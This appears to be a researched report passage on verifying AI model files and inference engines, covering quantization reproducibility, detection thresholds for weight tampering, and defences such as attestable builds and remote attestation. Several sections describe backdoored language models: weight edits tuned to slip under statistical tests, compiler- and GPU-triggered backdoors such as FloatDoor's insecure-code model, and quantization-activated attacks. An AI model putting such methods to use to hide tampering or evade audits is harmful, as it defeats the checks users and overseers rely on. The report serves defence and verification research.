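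| *C* | Calibration data | An "importance matrix", which shows how much each weight matters on sample text |
| *M* | Everything except weights | Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata |
| *E* | Build environment | The llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and floating-point settings |

As with software, comparing hashes settles the matter only if every environment that rebuilders might use gives the same bytes.

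### The census of 198 repositories

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined one file from each of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, except for two that had no GGUF model weights. They preferred files in the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M. They downloaded only each file's header, which contains the metadata, and checked whether the publisher provided the source weights, the importance matrix if there was one, and a record of the quantization program and build environment.

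None of the 198 repositories passed, partly because the GGUF format has no standard field for the build environment or the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai also searched the repositories' descriptions, called model cards. Nineteen listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the processor type used for quantization, or the floating-point setting that turned out to matter.

The sources were much easier to find. The weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 of the 198 repositories. This count includes cases where the weights came from the original developer's repository, and for a fine-tuned model those may be the parent model's weights. If the repository itself has to contain full-precision weights, the count falls to 111.

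### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher, bartowski. The files covered three sizes of Qwen3.5 and the older Qwen2.5-7B, each in Q4_K_M and the 8-bit format Q8_0. Bartowski had disclosed more than most publishers, including the full-precision files, the importance matrices and the llama.cpp releases. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights, because llama.cpp writes a local file path into the metadata.

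With only the information on the model cards, one of the eight files matched. Two more pieces of information made most of the difference:

- **The recipe for each tensor.** "Q4_K_M" sounds like a complete description, but the publisher had used other formats for some tensors in the Qwen3.5 models.
- **Floating-point contraction.** This compiler setting affects how the program rounds its calculations.

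| Files | Model card only | Both added, x86 | Both added, ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, Q4_K_M | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3.5, Q8_0 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

On x86, the usual processor type in PCs, the llama.cpp release used for Qwen3.5 already had contraction off for this code, so the recipe alone determined the result there. The recipe isn't really secret, since each GGUF header lists every tensor's format. Copying that list from the file under test doesn't make the test circular, because the formats don't determine the weights' values.

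The one failure on x86 came from an older llama.cpp release that adapted its code to the processor of the machine that compiled it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none gave a match, and the best reproduced 170 of the model's 339 tensors. On ARM, two Q8_0 files also failed, each because of one tensor in which blocks of zeros had different codes but the same numerical value.

Liu and Tsai also tried to recompute the importance matrix of the smallest Qwen3.5 model from the same weights and sample text, but none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005 per cent, but quantizing with the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A rebuilder therefore needs the publisher's own matrix, and the publisher has to record its hash.

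These repositories were unusually well documented, so the success rate of seven in eight can't be applied to all 198 census files. The trial shows that someone willing to guess the environment can rebuild at least three of the 198, but the true number is unknown.

### How a compiler setting changes stored weights

llama.cpp divides each tensor into small blocks. For every block it stores a scale, and for every weight a short whole-number code, so that

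weight ≈ scale × code.

Some formats also store a minimum value for each block. For formats such as Q4_K_M, the program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one that reproduces it with the smallest error.

These trials involve many calculations of the form *a* × *b* + *c*. A processor can round twice, after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both operations in one step and round once. Contraction lets the compiler choose the single step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088.

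Real processors keep many more digits, so the differences are tiny. But when two scales are almost equally good, a tiny difference can change which one the program stores, and that may change the codes it stores for the weights in that block. Unlike a timestamp, this difference is part of the model itself, so a rebuilder can't simply remove it before comparing files.

Liu and Tsai quantized one 1.5-billion-parameter model on an x86 machine and an ARM machine, using default settings. Repeated runs on the same machine always gave identical files, but for three of the four formats they tested, the files differed between the two machines. Compiling llama.cpp with `-ffp-contract=off` made the files match in all four formats. The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for repeatable quantization, had already reported both the problem and the fix.

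The setting had almost no effect on quality in Liu and Tsai's test. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06 per cent increase is within the margin of error, but they tested only one small model in one format on one collection of text. A proposal to make the setting llama.cpp's default was still open in September 2026.

### Unrecorded, unmatched and altered files

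The result of 0 in 198 could easily give the impression that popular model files are irreproducible or even suspicious. The census supports neither conclusion:

| Finding | What it means | Evidence from Liu and Tsai |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | A rebuilder has to guess at least one input | True of all 198 files, though at least three can be rebuilt exactly |
| Not reproducible | Repeating the build under the specified conditions gives different bytes | Not shown for any file; quantization was deterministic on each test machine |
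| Tampered with | Somebody changed the file in a way that honest quantization would not | Not shown for any file |

A failed rebuild, such as that of the older Qwen2.5-7B file, doesn't show which of these applies. In a pilot with a smaller Qwen2.5 model, Liu and Tsai made four honest rebuilds and got three different results, none of which matched the published file. The publisher most likely used yet another environment, but the mismatch alone doesn't rule out tampering.

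### Whether tampering can hide among harmless differences

If honest files differ slightly, an attacker might hide changes among those differences. Liu and Tsai tested this by altering quantized models and measuring how far each weight moved, relative to the spread of weights in its tensor.

In the 4-bit model, switching contraction on or off changed 0.22 per cent of the weights, typically by 0.014 of a standard deviation. Changing a weight's stored code by one step typically moved the weight by about 0.27 of a standard deviation, roughly twenty times as far. Counting the larger changes therefore separated random tampering from harmless variation quite well, but only when the amount of tampering exceeded a threshold called the detection floor.

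The smallest amount of tampering the test can detect depends on what the verifier knows. When comparing two particular ARM builds, the test reliably detected tampering that affected at least 0.02 per cent of a tensor's weights. For a verifier who has to allow for all the environments studied, the threshold rises to about 0.2 per cent. At that threshold, an attacker could make about two million small, random changes to the 1.5-billion-parameter model undetected. An attacker who changed only the weights with the smallest steps could hide about 4.7 million changes, though each would have less effect.

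Targeted changes are more dangerous because they can alter an answer without altering many weights. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token and uses it to calculate that token's score. Liu and Tsai made many tiny changes to one row, each of which raised the token's score. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Each change was too small for their statistics to detect.

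The attack worked on two of the three prompts tried. These trials inserted the altered row into a full-precision calculation and did not run the finished GGUF file in llama.cpp. Even so, the two successes show that a file can pass the statistical test and still be unsafe. Exact rebuilding doesn't have this weakness, because if all honest rebuilds give the same bytes, a file with even one changed weight will have a different hash.

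### What exact rebuilding would require

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a record of the recipe, the build environment, and hashes of the source weights, importance matrix and other inputs. Independent rebuilders could then repeat the quantization and publish their results in a public log. Repeating the quantization is much easier than rebuilding vLLM, since llama.cpp quantizes models on an ordinary processor. The main burden is downloading the source weights, about 14 GB for a model with seven billion parameters.

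Checking only a random part of the file would save little work against a careful attacker. If a file has *N* blocks and the attacker changed *m* of them, a verifier who checks *k* blocks finds at least one altered block with probability

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A seven-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of the size llama.cpp uses. If 100 are altered, the verifier has to check about 810,000, or 3 per cent, for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one is altered, she has to check 95 per cent of the file.

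Exact rebuilding also can't detect malicious inputs. In the published attack Mind the Gap, an attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. An honest rebuilder who starts from those weights gets the same harmful file with a matching hash. A publisher could also choose a harmful importance matrix or put malicious instructions in the chat template. The signed list would show which files the publisher used, but someone would still have to examine them.

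## Whether testing an engine's outputs can replace checking its code

A user who can't reproduce an engine's binary can still test its behavior by running the same model in two engines, or in the published binary and their own build, and comparing the answers to the same prompts. This takes no skill with compilers, and it also tests closed libraries such as cuBLAS, which nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild. But answers often differ even between untampered engines, and a tampered engine can still answer every test prompt correctly.

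### Why honest engines differ

A computer stores numbers with limited digits and rounds after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, an engine calculates the score of the token "yes" by adding 100, 0.4 and −100, and the token "no" has a score of 0.2.

| Order of addition | After the first step | Score of "yes" | Chosen token |
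|---|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) − 100 | 100.4, which rounds to 100 | 0 | "no" |
| (100 − 100) + 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | "yes" |

Neither engine has made a mistake. The number formats engines actually use keep more digits but have the same problem. In the common 16-bit format, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. Since the model continues from whichever token the engine picks, one different token can change the rest of the answer.

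A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial results. The kernel determines how it does this, and different GPUs often use different kernels. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01, and added their squares. The exact answer is 1, but an NVIDIA A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905.

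An engine's own optimizations also affect the order in which numbers are added. Most engines process several users' requests together in a batch, and a kernel may divide its sums differently for a batch of four than for a single request. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer on a busy server. With prefix caching, an engine reuses stored results for the beginning of a prompt it has seen before, so it processes the prompt in different pieces. Custom kernels add further differences. For example, llama.cpp keeps some intermediate sums at higher precision than other engines do. If two tokens have exactly equal scores, PyTorch picks the one with the lower ID, but the engine LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel threads happen to select.

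### Five engines running the same models

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much this matters by running five models on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama and scoring the answers on four benchmarks. They used Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. To exclude other causes, they used the same GPU throughout, sent one request at a time, always took the highest-scoring token, and repeated each test with twelve random seeds.

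The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points. It came from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Engine | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.5% |
| vLLM | 78.3% |
| SGLang | 78.2% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% |

Ollama is built around llama.cpp but scored 16 points lower, so rounding was an unlikely explanation. Pape and colleagues traced most of the gap to two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to each prompt, even with a setting that should have left the prompt unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This penalty is bad for mathematics, where the same numbers recur. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty in a separate test raised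 it by 11.7. LMDeploy had also added a start-of-text token, and scored 78.2 per cent without it.

Rounding had smaller effects. Turning off one optimization at a time changed scores by at most 3.5 points, or seven of the 198 questions on GPQA, a difficult science test. No optimization consistently raised or lowered scores.

Scores can be similar even when many answers differ. Ollama and Transformers gave different final answers to 27 per cent of the mathematics problems, and Pape and colleagues found that turning off an optimization changed some answers even where the total score stayed the same. A single engine's score can also vary with the seed. With the largest reasoning model, vLLM scored 69.3 per cent on GPQA, plus or minus 2.6 points across the seeds.

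### Disagreement as a sign of tampering

A tester who treated every disagreement as evidence of tampering would have flagged all five engines. She can reduce the false alarms by using the same GPU and software versions, giving both engines exactly the same tokens, and setting every option herself. She can also feed both engines the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token, instead of comparing finished answers, so that one early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. In Pape and colleagues' experiments, most engines typically stayed within about 1 per cent of the reference's probability for the top token until the answers diverged.

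Some disagreement between untampered engines will remain, and an attacker can hide falsified answers among those differences. Suppose two untampered engines give different answers to 5 per cent of questions. In a test of 1,000 questions, the tester expects about 50 disagreements, and anything from 36 to 64 would be unremarkable. An engine that falsifies one answer in 200 adds about five disagreements, which the tester would probably not notice.

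Output tests can still find large changes, and they find some faults that checking the code's origin cannot. A byte-for-byte rebuild of Ollama, for example, would have applied the same repetition penalty. The choice of engine can also affect safety. With the same DeepSeek model, the success rate of prompts designed to get around its safety training differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines, so a developer who tests a model's safety on one engine can't assume the result holds on another.

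### A compiler that inserts a backdoor

Some code changes alter the answers to almost no ordinary questions. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) made such a change to TVM, a widely used open-source deep learning compiler. Deep learning compilers, such as PyTorch's `torch.compile`, turn a model's operations into fast machine code. The modified TVM added a detector and a switch to the model without changing its weights. When the detector found a rare pattern in the input, the switch replaced the model's answer with one the attacker had chosen.

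The backdoor worked whenever its trigger was present and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the text version, the trigger was one of about 4.8 million possible patterns in the spacing of a repeated word, and it never occurred in Wikipedia. A tester who knew the general type of trigger could perhaps try all of them. The image version had 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many for any search to cover.

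Clifford and colleagues considered which existing tests would find the backdoor. Their answers are mostly arguments, not experiments, but they are convincing:

- Inspecting the training data or the weights can't help, because the compiler adds the backdoor afterwards.
- Standard test questions don't contain the trigger.
- Metamorphic testing compiles several versions of a model that should behave identically and compares their answers. It would find no difference, because all the versions answer ordinary questions correctly.
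- Running the model a second time with slight random noise added to the input would disable this trigger, but it doubles the computing cost, and an attacker could design a sturdier trigger.

They also examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool for analysing machine code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. They found those lines because they knew what to look for, and they considered detection impractical without that knowledge.

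Rebuilding the compiler itself would work better, provided the attacker had altered only its binary and not its public source.

### Unmodified compilers that activate a backdoor

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that compiling a model can activate a backdoor even if the compiler isn't malicious. The attacker publishes a specially trained model that behaves normally before it is compiled. Compiling it with an official compiler slightly changes the rounding, as compilation nearly always does, and the model amplifies this difference into a working backdoor.

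They tested six image-recognition models with three compilers (`torch.compile`, TVM and ONNX Runtime), on both an ordinary processor and a GPU:

| Measurement | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| How often the trigger produced the attacker's answer | About as often as guessing | 96.6 to 100% |
| Agreement between the two versions on ordinary images | – | At least 99.9% |

Four backdoor detectors rated the uncompiled models about as clean as untampered ones. The compiled models contained a backdoor, but comparing their answers with the originals' on ordinary images would not have revealed it. An attacker can also target a single configuration. One model's backdoor worked 99.8 per cent of the time with `torch.compile` on a GPU, but no better than chance with `torch.compile` on a CPU or with the other two compilers. The attack also worked on two small language models that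 classify text, but Chen and colleagues did not try it on models that write text.

The researchers then tested the 100 most-downloaded models they could find on Hugging Face. For 31 of them, they constructed images that the model classified differently after compilation. They had searched for images on which the model was almost undecided, where any rounding difference could change the result, so this is not evidence that anyone had planted backdoors.

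The proposed defences are incomplete. Further training of three of the models reduced the trigger's success rate from about 100 per cent to 24, 18 and 5 per cent, still above the 10, 10 and 1 per cent or so expected from guessing. Mathematical proofs that a compiler preserves a program's meaning don't yet cover rounding.

This attack gets past every check on the engine because the malicious part is in the model file. The compiler is genuine, and an independent rebuild of it also activates the backdoor. If the attacker is the model's publisher, the file's hash and signature are valid too.

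### Backdoors that depend on the hardware

Two studies from 2026 exploited rounding differences between processors instead of using the compiler. Möller and colleagues altered image-recognition models so that a chosen picture got one label on one type of NVIDIA GPU and a different label on another. They succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time for nearly every pair of GPUs. The exception was one model on two versions of the A100, which gave bit-identical results and so left no rounding differences to exploit. The method became unreliable when they targeted more than about four pictures in one model.

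In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to generative language models, and their backdoor needs no special input. They trained Qwen3-8B to write insecure code on an A100 but not on an H200. On a set of difficult programming tasks, 49 per cent of its programs had a security flaw on the A100 and 16 per cent on the H200. The rate was 12 per cent before they added the code-writing backdoor. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two points.

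An auditor who tested this model only on an H200 would have seen little wrong with it. But comparing its results on programming tasks across the two GPUs could have exposed the problem quite easily, because the model misbehaved often and without a secret trigger. Output testing works for this kind of attack if the tester includes the hardware that will serve users and measures the behavior that the attack changes.

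Loose and colleagues also tried to remove a simpler backdoor of the same type, which marked each answer with an invisible character showing the GPU model. Either running the model with 32-bit numbers or deleting a tenth of its weights cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent. They did not test these defences against an attacker who prepares for them. Higher precision does not stop every attack, since Möller and colleagues' attack and the compiler attack both worked with 32-bit numbers.

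### Making an engine repeatable

Rounding differences cause many of the false alarms and make the last three attacks possible, so removing them would help with both. A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order however many requests the engine processes together. If the engine's other optimizations are also repeatable, a prompt gets the same answer on a busy server as on an idle one. A user could then run the published binary and her own build on identical GPUs and expect every probability to match exactly, so any mismatch would need an explanation.

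Making outputs repeatable slows the engine, because the kernel can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work for each batch. The outputs are also repeatable only within one engine on one type of hardware. vLLM and llama.cpp would still add numbers in different orders, and so would an A100 and an H100. Even two builds of one engine could give different outputs if their compilers handled rounding differently, as happened with the quantized model files.

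Pape and colleagues consider it impractical to remove all numerical variation from engines that serve many users. They suggest that developers offer a slower, repeatable mode for tests. An operator could also use the plain Transformers library as a reference, but with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it produced only 12 tokens per second, compared with 137 for SGLang.

### Exact integer arithmetic

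Whole numbers avoid the problem. In the three-number example, a computer could count in tenths and add 1,000, 4 and −1,000. The answer is 4 in any order, as long as the computer has room for all the digits.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, an engine that does all its run-time calculations in integers. A small Qwen model gave identical scores for every token on an Apple laptop and an AMD server, whose processors use different instruction sets. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion parameters, gave the same results when split across three machines as on one, with matching hashes at all 46 layers. Someone could therefore check one computer's results by looking for an exact match on a different computer, which ordinary engines don't allow.

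This has several costs:

- Tritify is no faster than ordinary engines, and the one large demonstration was very slow. The three machines took 634 seconds, including set-up, to answer that the capital of France is Paris.
- GLM-4.5-Air needed 427 GB for its weights, twice as much as in the original 16-bit format.
- Converting the model changes it slightly. In a test with 512 positions, the small Qwen model's top token differed from the ordinary version's at three.
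- The results still depend on how the engine groups its work, because it adjusts its rounding to the largest number in each group. Processing a text all at once or one token at a time gave different numbers, though the same top tokens. According to Karim, another project, detllm, has solved this for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Karim has shown that a GPU and an ordinary processor give the same results for a single matrix multiplication, but not yet for a whole model. The paper discloses that Karim's company, Pelloran, sells verifiable inference services. Its November 2026 draft still lacks some of the hashes, commands and logs that outsiders would need to repeat the larger experiments.

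### Why matching answers are not enough

Suppose every honest engine gave exactly the same answers. A tester could then detect any altered answer she checked, but she would still have to check the right ones. If an engine falsifies a fraction *f* of its answers, and she recomputes *n* of them chosen at random, she finds at least one false answer with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

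If one answer in 100 is false, a tester who checks 300 randomly chosen answers has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false answer. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.03 per cent, and the tester would need to check about three million answers to reach 95 per cent.

The formula assumes that she samples from the answers that real users received. If she makes up her own prompts and none contains the trigger, every answer will be correct, no matter how many she checks. Recomputing real requests is better, but she needs access to users' private prompts and must reproduce the engine's running conditions. Recomputing all of them would catch every altered answer, at roughly the cost of running the service twice. Karim acknowledges that tritify has so far shown only that honest machines agree. Catching a dishonest one would also require rules for choosing the samples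 and for preventing the server from changing its records afterwards.

Output tests cannot detect an engine that sends every prompt to an attacker if its answers match a clean engine's bit for bit. Comparing answers would not have exposed the credential-stealing code in LiteLLM and agent-framework or the cryptocurrency miner in Ultralytics. An operator who blocks and logs the engine's outgoing connections is more likely to notice such code.

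## Systems that certify a build or a running engine

Several newer systems let a user check where a file came from, or what software a remote server is running, in about a minute or less. They provide a hardware signature or a mathematical proof, whereas an ordinary provenance attestation requires the user to trust a build service. These checks are useful because comparing answers can't show which code produced them, and few users will rebuild an engine themselves.

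Most of these systems use a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware shields from the rest of the computer, including the operating system and its administrators. Recent server processors from AMD and Intel can shield a whole virtual machine this way. They encrypt its memory and keep outside software from altering it unnoticed, although an administrator can still pause the virtual machine or shut it down. The processor can also sign a report of the software that started inside the virtual machine, and anyone can verify the signature with the manufacturer's certificates.

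### Attestable builds

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, moved compilation into such an environment. Their system, developed at the University of Cambridge and Johannes Kepler University Linz, works like this:

1. The host machine starts a fresh protected virtual machine from a public disk image.
2. Inside it, a small program called the Enclave Client starts a sandbox, a closed-off area for the build.
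3. The sandbox downloads the project's repository, including the build instructions, and reports the commit hash to the Enclave Client, which accepts this value only once.
4. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the hash of the finished file.
5. The Enclave Client has the hardware sign a statement that contains a fingerprint of the disk image, the commit hash and the file's hash.
6. The statement goes into a public log and to the users along with the file. The host then destroys the virtual machine.

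A user checks the signature and the log entry, and compares the hash in the statement with the hash of her own file. If a build machine later turns out to have been unsafe, users can also find the warning in the log.

The sandbox is necessary because the hardware's report covers only the software present at the start. A build runs whatever commands the project contains, so without the sandbox, a malicious build script could replace the recorded commit hash with the hash of a clean commit just before the hardware signs. The finished file's hash doesn't need this protection because a false hash wouldn't match the file the user downloads.

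The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so users have to trust Amazon's hardware and virtualization software as well as the processor. It works with GitHub's build service, and projects typically need to change fewer than ten lines of configuration.

Hugenroth and colleagues chose difficult software for their tests. They built the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler, four smaller programs and five Debian packages that still weren't reproducible, including the text editor Neovim. None of the source code needed changes.

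| Software | Sandbox on an ordinary host | Protected machine, standard sandbox | Protected machine, hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neovim | 185 seconds | 167 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Clang | 54 minutes | 63 minutes | 79 minutes |
| All eleven projects | 1 hour 22 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |

Starting the protected machine adds about 42 seconds to each build. Excluding that, total build time rose by 14 per cent with the standard sandbox and by 62 per cent with the hardened one, which intercepts every request the build makes to the operating system. The paper's abstract gives the 14 per cent figure, but that was measured with the weaker sandbox, and the sandbox protects the recorded commit hash. Neovim probably compiled faster on the protected machine because all its files were in memory.

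The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. They found no way for an attacker to change the code or the finished file undetected if the trusted hardware is sound.

They did not compile an inference engine. The method suits vLLM in one respect, since the build doesn't have to be deterministic and can use NVIDIA's closed compiler. The statement would identify that compiler but not show that it is harmless. Downloads during the build are a bigger difficulty, because the recorded commit belongs to the repository with the build instructions. vLLM's instructions fetch code from elsewhere, as LiteLLM's did when an attacker redirected them in October. The statement covers such code only if the project has pinned each download by hash.

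### Trust compared with an independent rebuild

An attestable build and an independent rebuild both connect a file to its source, but they ask the user to trust different things:

| | Independent rebuild | Attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| The user trusts | At least one rebuilder and that person's machine | The hardware maker, the disk image and the sandbox |
| Identical bytes every time | Necessary | Unnecessary |
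| Access to the source | Every rebuilder needs it | Only the build machine needs it |
| Work for each release | Every rebuilder compiles it again | One compilation, then quick checks |

Hugenroth and colleagues argue that attestable builds would have exposed the SolarWinds intrusion, because altering the build image changes the fingerprint that the hardware signs. They also think the method would have hindered the XZ attack by forcing the attacker to put the hidden instructions into a repository. The second claim is less certain, because distributions would have had to refuse archives without a signed fingerprint, and someone would still have had to notice the instructions.

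The user also needs to know which disk image to expect. The prototype's image is about 1.5 GB and contains the compilers, so whoever made it could have planted a backdoor like Thompson's. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend building the first image reproducibly but leave this for later work.

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system from the company Confidential.ai that takes this step. Outsiders can rebuild the virtual machine image for each Kettle release and calculate the fingerprint that AMD or Intel hardware should report for it. Only that image then has to be reproducible, rather than every package built on it. Kettle also records the hash of every dependency and build tool in SLSA's format.

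Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox. Arko and Asad plan to add one but maintain that the chain of evidence holds without it. That claim is doubtful, because a project's build scripts run in the same virtual machine as the program that writes the record. A script that took control of that program could have the hardware sign a false record. Arko and Asad give no measurements of Kettle's speed.

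The two approaches can work together. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest repeating a reproducible build on protected machines from several hardware makers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If the resulting files match, a user is protected against a compromised build machine as long as at least one maker's hardware is sound, even if she doesn't know which. The machines would still share the source and the compiler.

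*Attestable Audit* (2026) extends the idea to software whose source is secret. The public record contains only hashes of the source and build settings, and the fingerprint of the resulting program. Outsiders learn that a particular source produced the program, but they still need someone who has read that source to vouch for it.

### Zero-knowledge compilation

A mathematical proof could remove the need to trust a hardware maker. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, ran a compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that executes other programs and proves that it did so correctly. It translates every instruction and memory access into equations. It then produces a compact proof that the equations have a solution consistent with the stated input and output. (The name comes from an optional feature that hides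 the data, which open-source software doesn't need.)

For a compiler with identifier *I*, source code with hash *h*, and output *a*, the proof establishes this statement:

*The compiler with identifier I, run on an input with hash h, produced a.*

The identifier is a hash of the compiler's machine code, and the user and the publisher have to agree on it beforehand. They can both build the compiler from source and compare the results, or the user can accept the publisher's copy. Ron and Monperrus consider accepting the copy more practical, but a compiler with Thompson's backdoor would then still produce a valid proof.

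Researchers used the RISC Zero virtual machine and ChibiCC, a small C compiler written for teaching, to compile 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from two encryption libraries (31 from OpenSSL and 21 from libsodium). All 252 proofs passed verification. In further tests, they changed the compiler, the source or the output, or reused a proof for a different file, and verification failed each time, as it should.

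Producing a proof took a median of 79 seconds for the random programs, compared with 0.009 seconds for ordinary compilation. The slowest proof took more than 16 minutes. The proof for the largest program, which had 83 KB of source, was over 100 MB.

Checking a proof took about 50 seconds. Ron and Monperrus point out that this is faster than creating one, but a user with the source code could compile the typical test program more than 5,000 times in that time. For large programs, checking could still be faster than recompiling, because checking time barely grew with the size of the source. However, proving a large compilation is currently impractical. Creating a proof took roughly 10,000 times as long as compiling in these tests, and at that rate a one-hour build would need about 14 months.

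Proving a full inference engine poses other obstacles besides speed. The researchers selected individual source files that ChibiCC could handle, avoiding features such as inline assembly. llama.cpp is partly written in C++, which ChibiCC doesn't compile. The proof also ends at assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, so it doesn't cover the assembler and linker that turn this code into a finished program. Proving vLLM would also require running NVIDIA's closed GPU compiler inside the virtual machine.

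### Measured boot and remote attestation

Even a perfect build certificate describes only a file, so a user who wants to know what a remote server is running needs evidence from the server itself.

That evidence begins with measured boot. As a protected virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each component and combines it with the hashes so far. Arko and Asad give the rule as

new measurement = *H*(old measurement ‖ *H*(component)),

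where *H* is a hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other. The components include the firmware, the operating system's kernel with its start-up settings, and the disk image. The final value depends on every byte of every component and on their order. If an administrator loads an altered kernel, no later step can bring the measurement back to the expected value.

Remote attestation sends this measurement to the user:

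1. The user's device sends the server a random number.
2. The virtual machine creates a key pair for encrypted communication and gives the processor a hash of the public key and the random number.
3. The processor puts this hash in a report with the measurement and its own firmware version, and signs the report.
4. The device verifies the signature and compares the measurement with a list of acceptable ones.
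5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the virtual machine that holds the secret key can read it.

The random number prevents the server from sending an old report. Without the key in the report, an operator could forward a report from a properly configured machine and read the prompts on another one.

Large models also need a GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode and can sign their own reports. A user therefore has to check two reports or rely on software in the virtual machine to check the GPU's report.

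### A vLLM service with attestation

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents a research prototype that does this for vLLM. The processor's report covers the virtual machine image, the hashes of the containers, their start-up commands and the folders they can access. This makes it harder to tamper with vLLM after installation, because an operator who changes the start-up command or adds a folder of plugins also changes the report.

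A program in the measured software checks the GPU's report, and vLLM starts only if the GPU is genuine and in its protected mode. The measured container also holds the expected hashes of the model's weights, tokenizer and settings, and a loader checks the downloaded files against them. A user can therefore check the engine and the model together, but relies on the measured program to check the GPU.

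The extra checks need not slow a service much. *EnclaveX* (2026) combines attestation of the virtual machine, the GPU and the individual application, and found that attesting the application added only about 1 per cent to the time taken by the other two. However, the verification software in the experiment could not fully check the measurements that NVIDIA's H200 GPU reports.

The report doesn't list GPU kernels that vLLM compiles after it starts. From the measured compiler, its inputs and a cache that was empty at the start, a user can only infer that these kernels are sound. Container hashes also don't show which source code the vLLM binary was built from, so someone still has to rebuild it or produce an attestable build.

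Customers of the large AI services generally can't make any of these checks. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attested inference through its API, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs the best-known consumer service of this kind. Private Cloud Compute answers requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains the original design from 2024, in which the servers use Apple's own processors. A software release reaches the user's device check as follows:

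1. Apple prepares a software image and enters its measurements in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected.
2. A server starts the image. A security chip, the Secure Enclave, loads a signed list of permitted programs that nobody can change while the server runs.
3. When a user makes a request, her device asks for available servers and receives a small selection.
4. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the log.
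5. It encrypts the request only for the servers that pass. The equipment that distributes requests among the servers can't read it.
6. A server answers the request and then deletes the data.

Apple's design restricts code that appears after start-up more tightly than vLLM can. The servers have no remote login for administrators. They also can't compile new machine code while running, so an engine that relies on `torch.compile` could not work under the same rule.

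Outsiders can inspect Apple's Private Cloud Compute software but can't rebuild all of it, because Apple publishes a binary of every production image and only some of the source code. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reported that the published source includes the code for attestation and for the check on the user's device. Researchers can also run the images in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of its log entry, or once it has released the related software updates, if that is sooner. A device may therefore trust a release that nobody outside Apple has yet been able to examine, although Apple can't later deny having used it.

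Public inspection has already uncovered a serious flaw, described in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). A researcher using Apple's simulated server found that an attacker could exploit the program that sets up each machine to write files with full administrator rights. The finding earned a $150,000 reward. Attestation could not have flagged the program, because it was exactly the one Apple had published.

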